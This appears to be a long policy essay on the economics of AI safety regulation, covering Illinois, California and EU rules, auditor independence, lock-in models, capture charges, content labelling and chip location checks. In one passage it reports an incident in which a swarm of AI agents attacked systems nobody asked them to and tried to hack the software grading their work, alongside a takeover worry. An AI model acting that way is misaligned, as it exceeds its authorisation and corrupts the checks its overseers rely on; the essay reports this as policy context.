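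Illinois copied much of this in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026, and added the audit requirement, which starts in January 2028. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the start of a shift from asking companies to document their safety work to asking them to prove that it works as intended.

A bipartisan draft bill in Congress from June 2026 would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require audits of the leading laboratories twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If it passed, auditors would lose the market that state laws guarantee them, but the federal requirement would guarantee them a larger one.

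The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Providers of high-risk systems can often check their own compliance, but AI that is part of a regulated product may need an outside assessor. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) note that the Act relies heavily on technical standards, and they cite research suggesting that the companies subject to those standards influence the bodies that write them.

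A provider of a biometric system can check its own system if it follows an official European standard. Without such a standard, it must go to an accredited body, so late standards bring assessors more work. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them because the standards were not ready.

| Rule | Timing | What the company can do itself | What it needs from outside |
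|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety plan, model reports, incident reports | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same, plus registration | Nothing |
| Illinois SB 315 | Registration from January 2027, plan and audit from January 2028 | The same, plus registration | A yearly audit |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | Documentation, risk assessment, incident reports | Outside evaluation under the voluntary code, with exceptions |
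| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | First set for August 2026, with a delay proposed | Internal checks for many systems | An accredited assessor for some |
| EU and California rules on labelling AI content | EU first set for August 2026; California first set for January 2026, then moved to August 2026 | Adding labels and detecting its own | In practice, a shared labelling standard |
| Chip location checks | Proposed in the United States | Little, unless it makes the chip | The chip maker's cooperation |

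### Evaluators who test models

Evaluators test what a model can do, for example whether it gives useful help with a biological weapon. Auditors check whether a company has kept to its safety plan and the law. The Illinois audit is a compliance check of this kind, so it does not directly guarantee work for evaluators.

The European code comes closer. Companies that sign it agree to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models. They are excused if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look early for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The second exception stops a scarce supplier from holding up a product, as does the Minnesota bills' exemption for saw makers who cannot get a patent licence. But it also gives developers who don't want outside testing a reason not to search hard for an evaluator.

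Few organizations evaluate AI models independently. METR, a nonprofit in California, and Apollo Research, based in London, have both tested models for leading developers. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work with public money. METR relies on donations and has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Evaluators funded this way have less reason to please developers, but they depend on donors and governments to grow.

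No patent keeps newcomers out of safety testing, but good tests have to stay secret. If a developer trains a model on the questions, the model may do well without the ability or restraint the test is meant to measure. An evaluator with a large private set of tests therefore has something rivals cannot copy. Developers own many tests too, and sometimes they own one that an outsider runs. The research group Epoch AI acknowledged after launching its FrontierMath benchmark that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, not safety, but the same arrangement could arise with a safety test.

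The approval bottleneck here is access to the model, which the developer controls. Burnat and Davidson cite research finding that a rigorous audit requires access to the model's weights, training data and test records, not just its public interface. The developer can choose which evaluators get that access and for how long. An evaluator with years of experience with one company's systems also becomes harder to replace. A newcomer would use different tests, making it hard to tell whether a change in results came from the model or the tests.

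### Auditors for Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires whoever does the yearly audit to have "demonstrated competence", including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but not on terms that depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, though the developer can insist that auditors read them on its premises and take no notes.

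The act's audit section does not name a body to accredit auditors. The developer decides whether a firm is competent, and the attorney general can challenge the choice later. This is closer to the American system for truckers' logs, in which vendors vouched for their own devices, than to the Canadian one. It lets new firms enter the market without waiting for accreditation. But the act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants developed for company finances, and frontier AI has no equally settled standards.

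Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that these conditions will significantly shrink the pool of candidates in the short term. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The ban on financial interests could also rule out some obvious candidates. PwC, one of the four biggest accounting firms, became a reseller of OpenAI's products in 2024. If that counts as a financial interest, PwC cannot audit OpenAI.

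The Digital Services Act, an earlier European law on large online platforms, also requires companies to pay for a yearly independent audit. In the first round, accounting firms such as EY and KPMG audited several of the largest platforms, but FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a much smaller company, audited Wikipedia. So a new audit requirement can bring in specialists as well as the big firms. But the Act covers more companies than the Illinois law, and their systems are probably easier to audit than a frontier model.

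Illinois auditors will have very few customers. Suppose ten developers qualify, and each pays $2 million for an audit that costs $1 million to carry out. An audit firm also spends $4 million a year on specialists and secure facilities, however many clients it has. The ten contracts leave $10 million to cover these fixed costs, enough for two firms but not three. Audits twice a year, as in the federal draft, could support five.

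Even a sole auditor could not charge whatever it liked, because an AI developer can keep selling its model without an audit. In the worked example, a buyer who refused the safety device lost the whole machine. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a missed audit counts as one violation, a developer that cared only about money would not pay much more for an audit than the penalty. Most would pay more to avoid the bad publicity, but the limit is still far below the value of the right to sell a frontier model. Making the audit a condition of release would protect the public better but would also give auditors much more power over price.

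The section doesn't limit how often a developer may change auditors or how long it may keep the same one. Switching is harder in practice because the outgoing auditor takes its understanding of the company with it, and the limits on notes and copies mean that much of this knowledge exists only in the memories of the auditor's employees. A company that has just crossed the revenue threshold has 90 days before its duty to hire an auditor begins, so it may have to take whichever qualified firm is free.

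Nobody can yet observe entrenchment among these auditors, because the duty does not begin until 2028. Other sellers are already using the law in their marketing. Airia, which sells AI governance software, tells organizations that they need systems to generate "audit-ready documentation automatically", and warns that the duties will reach them through contracts with developers. The technology reseller Carahsoft has a sheet on the law, *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), under the heading "Technology by Policy". The act applies to only a few developers and does not require anyone to buy such software. *Frontier Alignment Is Being Converted Into Compliance Infrastructure*, from the unsigned newsletter aidatumpoint, predicts that laboratories, cloud platforms and assurance firms will gain most from audit rules, but it offers no sales or market-share figures.

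### A model of lock-in and paper compliance

Audits matter most where an AI company's customers cannot easily leave. Burnat and Davidson, of the University of Bath, published a model of this problem in July 2026. In it, the customer is locked in to the AI developer, such as a hospital that has built its records system around one company's AI model. They do not model a developer's dependence on its auditor.

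The developer first chooses how open its system is to inspection and how much to spend on making it safer. If the system meets a required minimum of openness, the customer adopts it and decides how closely to monitor it. If harm follows, the developer pays a penalty only when someone has produced usable evidence.

Three equations drive the result. The chance of harm is θ − e, where θ is the chance without any safety work and e is the reduction that the developer's work achieves. The chance of producing evidence is

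p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

where t is the system's openness, m is the customer's monitoring, and α and β set how much each contributes. Finally, the share of its losses that the customer can recover with good evidence is δ ÷ (1 + s), where s is the cost of switching. When s is 9, evidence is worth a tenth of what it would be if switching cost nothing.

Disclosing more than the rules require costs the developer money and makes a penalty more likely, so it discloses only the minimum. The locked-in customer sees little point in monitoring because it can do little about what it finds. Less monitoring produces less evidence, so the developer expects smaller penalties and spends less on safety. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance, in which the developer meets every visible requirement but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

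The developer's safety work comes to

e = (λF ÷ k) × [1 − exp(−αt − βm) ÷ (1 + βm) + Δ]

up to a maximum of θ, at which point no harm remains. Here λF is the size of the penalty, k is the cost of safety work, and Δ is the extra risk of punishment that comes from independent audits. The division by 1 + βm reflects a further incentive: a developer knows that customers will monitor a safer system less.

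In the paper's worked example, θ is 0.6, the required openness is 0.2, and the other constants are 1. The third and fourth rows of the table apply the same equations to weaker audits than those in the paper.

| Setting | Switching cost (s) | Audit strength (Δ) | Safety work (e) | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-in customer, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching, no audit | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
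| Locked-in customer, weak audit | 9 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Locked-in customer, moderate audit | 9 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Easier switching, strong audit | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

Their main result is that a strong enough independent audit ends proxy compliance, no matter how locked in the customer is. In the example, the threshold for audit strength is about 0.419 at any switching cost. The last row therefore succeeds because of the audit. Easier switching adds nothing there, but it does help when audits are weak or missing. Prompt, complete incident reports help as audits do, by giving the regulator evidence that does not depend on the customer.

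The model has one developer and one period, takes switching costs as given, and uses invented numbers, so it cannot predict how much any real law would achieve. Real audits also differ from Δ because an audit in the model is independent by definition. Burnat and Davidson accept that a captured or ceremonial audit would add little.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, is more optimistic about minimum standards. He models one AI provider selling to several competing firms and finds that an enforced minimum level of safety raises investment, though a strict one cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market. His model covers everyday failures such as toxic output and bad advice, not catastrophes. It assumes the minimum can be enforced, which Burnat and Davidson doubt. If they are right, his result depends on someone who can measure safety and has no reason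 to misreport it.

### Whether paid auditors go easy

Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the result, the crudest form of this problem. But the developer still picks the auditor every year. An auditor that expects to keep a $2 million-a-year contract for ten years could lose up to $20 million if a harsh report drives the client away.

Enron's collapse is a famous warning from financial auditing. In 2000 the energy company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts, and Congress then barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The case does not prove that the fees caused Andersen's failure, since many auditors with similar contracts had no such scandal.

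An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence. Each industrial plant there had to choose and pay its own auditor to measure its pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), changed the rules for a random group of plants. Auditors in that group were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Under the old system, 29% of readings wrongly showed a plant meeting the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to file such a false report, and the plants they audited then polluted less. Because the changes were made together, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

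Frontier AI auditors may have more reputation to lose than pollution auditors in Gujarat. Illinois also requires the lead auditor to sign the report and the developer to publish it within 30 days. But the developer may redact trade secrets and security details, and the state is entitled only to a redacted copy, so a reader who disagrees with the auditor may be unable to see the evidence. Burnat and Davidson also cite earlier studies of AI audits in which the companies negotiated the data, the measures and the right to publish. In their example, lowering audit strength from 0.42 to 0.1 raises the chance of harm from zero to 28%.

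A developer's freedom to change auditors keeps the price of audits down, but it also lets the developer leave a strict auditor for a lenient one. Changing suppliers did not have this drawback for saw brakes or airbags.

### Labels on AI-generated content

The AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video to mark the output so that software can recognize it as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, interoperable and robust as far as technically feasible. California requires large providers to offer a free tool that detects content their own systems generate. From 2027 it will also require large online platforms to detect origin data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body.

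The leading specification comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under C2PA, the software that makes an image attaches a signed record of how it did so, and altering the record later breaks the signature. The record is easy to remove, for instance by taking a screenshot, so companies also use watermarks, which are patterns hidden in the content itself. The Commission's first draft code on labelling, from December 2025, called for combining methods because none was enough alone.

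Exclusive rights are a small problem for C2PA, because its members publish the specification openly and agree to license the necessary patents free of charge. Approval is a bigger problem, because software that reads the records trusts a signature only if its certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's list, and products must go through a conformance programme to get such a certificate. A small developer could meet the law with its own method, but platforms might not recognize its labels. Several of the companies that run the list are also regulated incumbents, so they have some say over which rivals' labels are trusted. There is no evidence so far that they have used this influence to exclude anyone.

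Watermarks raise the other problem, switching costs. Each company's watermark usually needs its own detector, so a platform that wants to catch images from ten generators may need ten detectors. Once platforms have installed the largest companies' detectors, they have little reason to add one for a newcomer. A duty to share detectors would help, but wide access also makes it easier to learn how to remove the watermark.

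California's rule for platforms names no technology. But if C2PA is still the only widely adopted specification when the rule takes effect, platforms will in practice have to use it, just as carmakers could meet the 1970 car safety rule only with airbags.

### Location checks on AI chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have a way of verifying their location before export. Its sponsors want to stop smugglers from diverting chips to China.

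The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than 300,000 km a second, so

distance ≤ 300,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 km of the server, which rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. The chip must also prove its identity with a secret key, or a smuggler could have another machine in Singapore answer for it.

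That key gives the chip maker a kind of exclusive right. Many organizations could run the servers, but only Nvidia can build such a check securely into an Nvidia chip. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed location software that customers could choose to install. The company has publicly opposed compulsory "kill switches" and back doors in its chips.

Nvidia would probably gain little from the mandate, even as the only seller of its own location check. It already sells the whole chip and can charge what buyers will pay, like the carmaker without rivals in Friedman's seat belt problem. If the check worries foreign buyers, some could switch to Chinese chips. Nvidia was also dominant before any location rule, and its customers have invested heavily in software written for its chips.

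Firms that run the servers would be easier to replace, as long as chip makers publish how their chips respond to location requests. If each maker used its own private method, a data center with chips from three companies might need three verification services, and an independent verifier would need each maker's permission to enter the market.

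## Do AI safety rules favour the leading laboratories?

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI asked governments for stricter rules on their own industry. Critics on the left and officials in the Trump administration suspected both companies of trying to shut out competition. The rules would apply to the two companies as well, so a rule favours them only if it costs them less than it costs competitors trying to catch up. Some of the rules under discussion would do that, though mostly not for the reason critics usually give.

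### What the laboratories asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that graded their work. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He argues that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

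Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked for legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a general pacing of the frontier. He has also called for AI models to pass technical tests, as airplanes do under the Federal Aviation Administration.

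In *The AI policy window is open*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national rules that would apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" but not to startups and researchers. He wrote that the rules should not entrench incumbents. He also argued that laboratories now largely write their own safety rules, so public standards would reduce their power. On September 21, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI also proposed international standards, with common measurements and incident reports, and asked the United States to take the lead.

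Both companies want rules that bind their competitors, and they have a respectable reason. A laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to the others, as OpenAI argued again in a proposal described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). An honest laboratory would therefore ask for rules that cover everyone, but so would one that only wanted to burden its rivals, so the wording of the request is weak evidence of motive. The sacrifices a company makes are better evidence. OpenAI says that it weakened its competitive position by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and Anthropic opened itself to evaluators before any law required it.

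### The charge of capture

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that Amodei believes what he writes, but that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic. The company was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. It wanted the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already did. Large trucking companies had the same advantage when electronic logs became compulsory.

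Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. If Anthropic's backers pay them well, they depend on the company, and if they earn a fifth of what its engineers earn, they will eventually apply for a job there. The arrangement reminds him of Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator, says it takes no payment from developers, which addresses the worry about dependence but makes the worry about low pay worse.

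Other critics on the left also want regulation, but do not want the laboratories to write it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls President Trump a fool for saying that no rules are needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them. The administration has also used the language of capture, in response to the companies' request for relief from antitrust law (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Both camps agree that the laboratories have an interest in the outcome, but one concludes that the state should write tougher rules and the other that it should refuse the companies' request. Knowing who would gain from a rule does not settle which camp is right, because that also depends on how dangerous the technology is.

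Another complaint is that the big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download, erode their commercial edge (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). But the warnings also followed a summer of faster progress and a serious incident, so the timing is consistent with either commercial self-interest or real concern about safety.

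Leading competitors have been friendlier than the theory might suggest. Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. They may share his fears, or they may expect to be among the few companies that can afford the rules. Smaller laboratories and the developers of downloadable models have the most to lose.

But large firms have not always asked for regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, though they were large enough to absorb its costs easily. Lehane acknowledges that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four California bills it backed in September 2026, and attributes the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. Peltzman's account of regulation suggests another explanation, that firms resist a rule while they can and try to shape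 it once it looks inevitable. By September 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws on frontier AI.

OpenAI's plan for federal legislation fits that second explanation fairly well. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organization, reads it as a proposal to write the existing state laws into federal law and then stop states from adding their own. A company that already obeys the state laws would pay very little more under a federal copy and would avoid many different sets of rules. However, Lehane says that common rules should not freeze the requirements, and OpenAI supported Illinois's compulsory audits, which go further than California's law.

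### What a fixed cost does to a small developer

The usual economic argument is that fixed compliance costs favour large AI developers, just as they favour large carmakers. Suppose a safety plan, reports and an audit together cost any developer $2 million a year. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 40% |
| $50 million | 4% |
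| $500 million | 0.4% |
| $50 billion | 0.004% |

The burden on the smallest company is ten thousand times the burden on the largest, and no startup could survive the burden in the first row for long. But the American frontier laws don't apply to the smallest company. Most of California's duties start at $500 million in revenue, so the heaviest burden under that law in the example is 0.4%.

Even if the law did cover the company with $5 million in revenue, the leading laboratories would gain only if that company competed for their customers. A startup that builds a scheduling assistant on a laboratory's model doesn't hold down the price of frontier models, and if it failed, the laboratory would lose a customer. The leaders would gain if the rules discouraged investors from backing a startup that might train a frontier model in five years' time. That effect would be hard to detect, because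 there would be no bankruptcy to count.

Europe's rules on high-risk AI systems do apply to small firms. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together that is 5% to 9% of the system's value. The estimate predates the final text and does not cover frontier models, so it is a poor guide to what a frontier laboratory would spend. But it suggests that the capture argument applies better to the high-risk rules than to the frontier laws that attract most of the accusations.

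### What a threshold changes

An exemption for small developers removes the heavy burden on the smallest companies but creates a sudden cost at the revenue threshold. In the example, a company with $499 million in revenue pays nothing, and one with $501 million pays $2 million. If a company keeps half of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $4 million of revenue to make up that loss. A company that expected to end the year between $500 million and $504 million would therefore do better to stay below the threshold, though hardly any company will be in that position.

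The jump becomes more serious as the duties become more expensive. Suppose embedded evaluators, secure facilities and waiting time bring the yearly cost to $50 million. That is 10% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold and 0.1% for one with $50 billion. Companies expecting revenue between $500 million and $600 million would have a reason to stay below the threshold, although one that doubles its revenue every year would pass through that range in about three months. The lasting effect would be on middle-sized laboratories, which would face costs 100 times larger than the leaders' relative to revenue and are the companies most likely to take customers from them. A legislature could soften this by phasing in the duties as revenue rises from, say, $500 million to $2 billion.

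A fixed threshold based only on computing power reaches smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training at California's threshold of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, and the $2 million for compliance adds 1.4%. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the same training run costs about $14 million and compliance adds 14%. A revenue threshold keeps smaller companies exempt, but it can also exempt a laboratory that has billions from investors and no product to sell, however capable its models are.

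### Whether AI could make compliance cheap

Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier, in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026), reply that AI systems could do much of the work of complying with AI rules. They suggest that some rules could take effect only once automation has brought the cost of compliance below a set level.

If automation cut the $2 million in the example by 90%, compliance would cost the smallest company 4% of its revenue and the largest 0.0004%. The small company would still spend a share of its revenue ten thousand times larger, but it could now afford to. Automation is most plausible for paperwork such as drafting reports and collecting test records. It helps less with the duties that Anthropic and OpenAI are now asking for, which require somebody independent to look inside the company or make the company wait for a result.

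Two problems remain even when a rule requires paperwork. The best AI for doing the paperwork may come from the leading laboratories, in which case a small developer would be buying its compliance from its competitors. And a rule that takes effect only when a cheap tool exists gives the companies it will bind a reason not to build one, much as New Jersey's law on smart guns discouraged anyone from selling the first. This second problem is smaller for paperwork than for guns, because many software firms outside the rule would be glad to sell the tool.

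### What a slowdown does to the gap between laboratories

Most of the capture debate is about paperwork, but the proposals of late 2026 would also limit how fast companies may improve their models. The effect on competition depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leading laboratory's model scores 100 on a capability scale, a follower's model scores 70, and each company could add 10 points a month.

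| Rule | Leader after six months | Follower after six months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 160 | 130 | 30 |
| Both may add at most 5 points a month | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| Only the leader is limited to 5 points a month | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| Neither may go above 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 |

A limit on the rate of AI progress that applies to every laboratory preserves the leader's advantage, even if compliance costs the followers nothing. Followers can catch up if the limit applies only to the leader, or if the rule sets a ceiling on capability instead. Amodei's September essay discusses limits on the rate of progress, and says a coordinated strategy would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Critics could fairly quote that sentence against him. He was answering the worry that caution only helps less careful competitors, but a rule that preserves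 the advantage of careful leaders preserves the advantage of any leader, careful or not.

OpenAI's proposal from around the beginning of December is closer to a ceiling. It would limit how far future systems may exceed human abilities, and raise the limit in stages as developers show that their safeguards work. On the arithmetic alone, this design protects the leading laboratories less, but a good deal depends on the test. OpenAI wants the first test to measure how well people can monitor a model, and has left the pass mark open. If the leaders help to set it, they may choose a level that their own monitoring tools already reach and a follower's do not, so that the ceiling would hold back only the followers.

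The scale in the table also leaves out many factors. Followers may be slower than the leader for reasons no rule affects, such as having fewer chips, and a leader that has to wait can use the time to improve its products or cut their cost.

### The request for an antitrust exemption

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on how much they will produce or how fast they will innovate. Suppose two laboratories each spend $10 billion a year on training, mainly to keep up with each other. If they agree to spend $5 billion each, neither loses customers to the other and each saves $5 billion. They would save the same amount whether they were worried about safety or only wanted the profit, so an enforcer cannot easily tell their motive from the agreement.

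Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Law360 reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Congress has also considered a much narrower bill, proposed in the summer, that would protect companies that work together against security threats. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support it because fear of antitrust suits can deter legitimate cooperation. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Telling a competitor how hackers are attacking its models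 gives nobody control over price or output. The main risk to competition is that large laboratories share warnings only among themselves and leave smaller developers exposed.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust specialists whether competing firms that agree to slow down deserve special protection. It published their replies without names or a count. Most opposed a statutory exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as a Justice Department business review letter, which tells a company whether the department intends to challenge a plan. One respondent cited a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another preferred direct regulation to any agreement among developers, and at least one was willing to consider an exemption.

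One reply raised a legal problem for the laboratories that guidance may not solve. Under the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*, courts arguably cannot excuse a loss of competition because it brings some other benefit. The society had banned its members from bidding competitively, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, and it lost. On this reading, a laboratory that stopped training because its rivals had agreed to stop could not defend itself by proving that the pause made people safer.

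If Congress or an agency set the limit itself, the laboratories would need no exemption, because companies that obey a government rule are not conspiring with one another. The exemption therefore matters mainly for private agreements, but those agreements would bind only the companies that signed them. Outsiders would gain customers while the members waited, and the members would soon want a law to cover the outsiders too. The best argument for the exemption is speed, since an agreement could be ready in weeks and Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI.

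The laboratories are also considering a more permanent arrangement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. Brokers who deal with the public must belong to the brokers' body, which a federal agency supervises. An AI body would have little power over newcomers if it were voluntary, but a great deal if developers needed its approval before they could sell, and Stigler would have expected its founders to use that power. Lehane writes that industry standards would add to mandatory federal rules, not replace them, which leaves open whether those rules would one day make the body's standards compulsory.

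### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and change the model, including by training away its safety features, and the developer cannot withdraw it. For these developers, the kind of duty the law imposes matters more than fixed costs.

Lehane says that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and that most open models compete on cost and control, not at the frontier. In the same post he argues that developers should have to monitor advanced models for behaviour that violates human intent. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do this for every customer. An open-weight developer can do it during training and for its own staff's use, but not when other people run the model on their own machines. A law requiring monitoring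 of all use would name no technology, but only hosted models could satisfy it, however much an open-weight developer spent.

A safety rule can be worded to avoid favouring the leading laboratories. Early versions of California's SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down, and open-weight developers objected that they could not do so once others had copies. The legislature then limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork, but not the most capable ones.

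Exempting open models completely would be hard to defend, because a company can switch off a hosted model that turns out to help people make biological weapons, but copies of a downloaded one would remain in use. A test before release would be fair to both kinds if it measured each model as people will be able to use it, which means testing hosted models with their safeguards in place and open models after a determined tester has tried to remove them. Open models would fail more often, because their safeguards are easier to remove.

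Such a test would still help the leading laboratories, since it would keep some cheap competitors off the market. It would also hurt customers. Several companies can host the same downloaded model, so a hospital using one can switch hosts without switching models and depends less on any one supplier. How much the law should give up to keep that option depends on how dangerous the most capable open models are, which a regulator can test. The laboratories have a commercial interest in the results, which is a reason for someone else to run the tests.

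## How an AI safety requirement could keep suppliers replaceable

Suppose a legislature forbids developers above a size threshold to release a new model until an outside evaluator has tested it for dangerous capabilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. This rule would go well beyond the Illinois audit, which, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains, checks whether a developer follows the safety framework it wrote for itself. The rule would also be worth far more to whoever sells the test, because a developer that skipped the test could not release its model.

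### A clause that creates a monopoly

A drafter in a hurry might write something like this, with an invented institute and an invented benchmark:

> A developer may not release a covered model until the Model Testing Institute certifies that the model scores below 20% on the Pathogen Knowledge Test.

That sentence creates all four routes to lock-in. The benchmark's owner can refuse to license the questions or raise the fee. No other body can certify a model, however good its tests are. The institute does all the testing, so it alone can spread the cost of specialists and secure computers over many tests. It also holds the records of every developer's earlier models, which a new testing body would lack if the law later allowed one.

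Suppose ten developers each release four models a year, and each release earns $50 million in profit. A commercial institute could charge almost $50 million for a test that costs $300,000 to run, just as the vendor in the worked example could charge for access to the whole machine. A nonprofit institute would probably charge less but might still be slow. If each test takes three weeks, an institute with one team can finish only 17 of the 40 tests the developers need each year.

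A longer clause could cover the same danger without handing it to one supplier.

| Subject | Weak version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must show | A score below 20% on one benchmark | High confidence that the model gives no significant help to a non-expert making a biological weapon |
| Patents and test materials | Nothing | Owners promise licences at a published price before the rule becomes final |
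| Start date | Fixed | When two independent evaluators are ready, or after 12 months with a public evaluator as backup |
| Who tests | One named institute | Any accredited evaluator, assigned by the regulator, with rotation and published error rates |
| Records | The institute keeps them | A common format that passes to the next evaluator |
| Test questions | Secret, owned by the institute | Secret questions that the regulator renews, with old ones released where safe |
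| Drafting | Nothing | Anyone who proposes wording discloses what they sell |
| Duration | Indefinite | Approved methods lapse after two years unless the regulator renews them |

### Why a result is harder to define for AI than for saws

If a rule requires a result instead of a score on a particular benchmark, any evaluator with a sound method can do the work, and the benchmark's owner no longer has an exclusive right to it. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) suggests a similar test for evaluators of biological risk. An evaluator's work would have to justify "high confidence" that skilled attackers could not use a model to help terrorists produce listed toxins. A group of experts would decide what counts as high confidence and make the criterion more specific over time. This would give the experts a good deal of discretion and lead to disputes that a required score of 20% would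 have avoided.

The CPSC had an easier job with table saws than AI regulators have, because the depth of a cut is easy to measure and researchers knew roughly how deep a cut could be and still heal. Hadfield and Clark point out that the EU's AI Act and the voluntary American risk framework call for developers to identify and reduce risks but do not specify how to measure a risk or how much risk is acceptable. The international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, also leaves those technical choices to each company.

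Hadfield and Clark describe a 2024 Chinese standard that requires developers of generative AI services to build a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of these, and no more than 5% of a second set that it ought to answer. An inspector can check this easily, but a model that just passes still answers one forbidden question in 20. If its failures were independent, someone who tried 20 such questions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

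Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. If a model gives dangerous help in a share p of attempts, the chance that n independent attempts all miss it is

(1 − p)^n

If a system fails with probability p on each attempt, an evaluator needs about 3 ÷ p attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A failure that happens once in 100,000 attempts takes about 300,000 attempts to find. Software can make that many, but real attackers will also try approaches that the software does not. The saw tests needed only eleven runs per saw because each run gave a measurement, and the measurements were close together.

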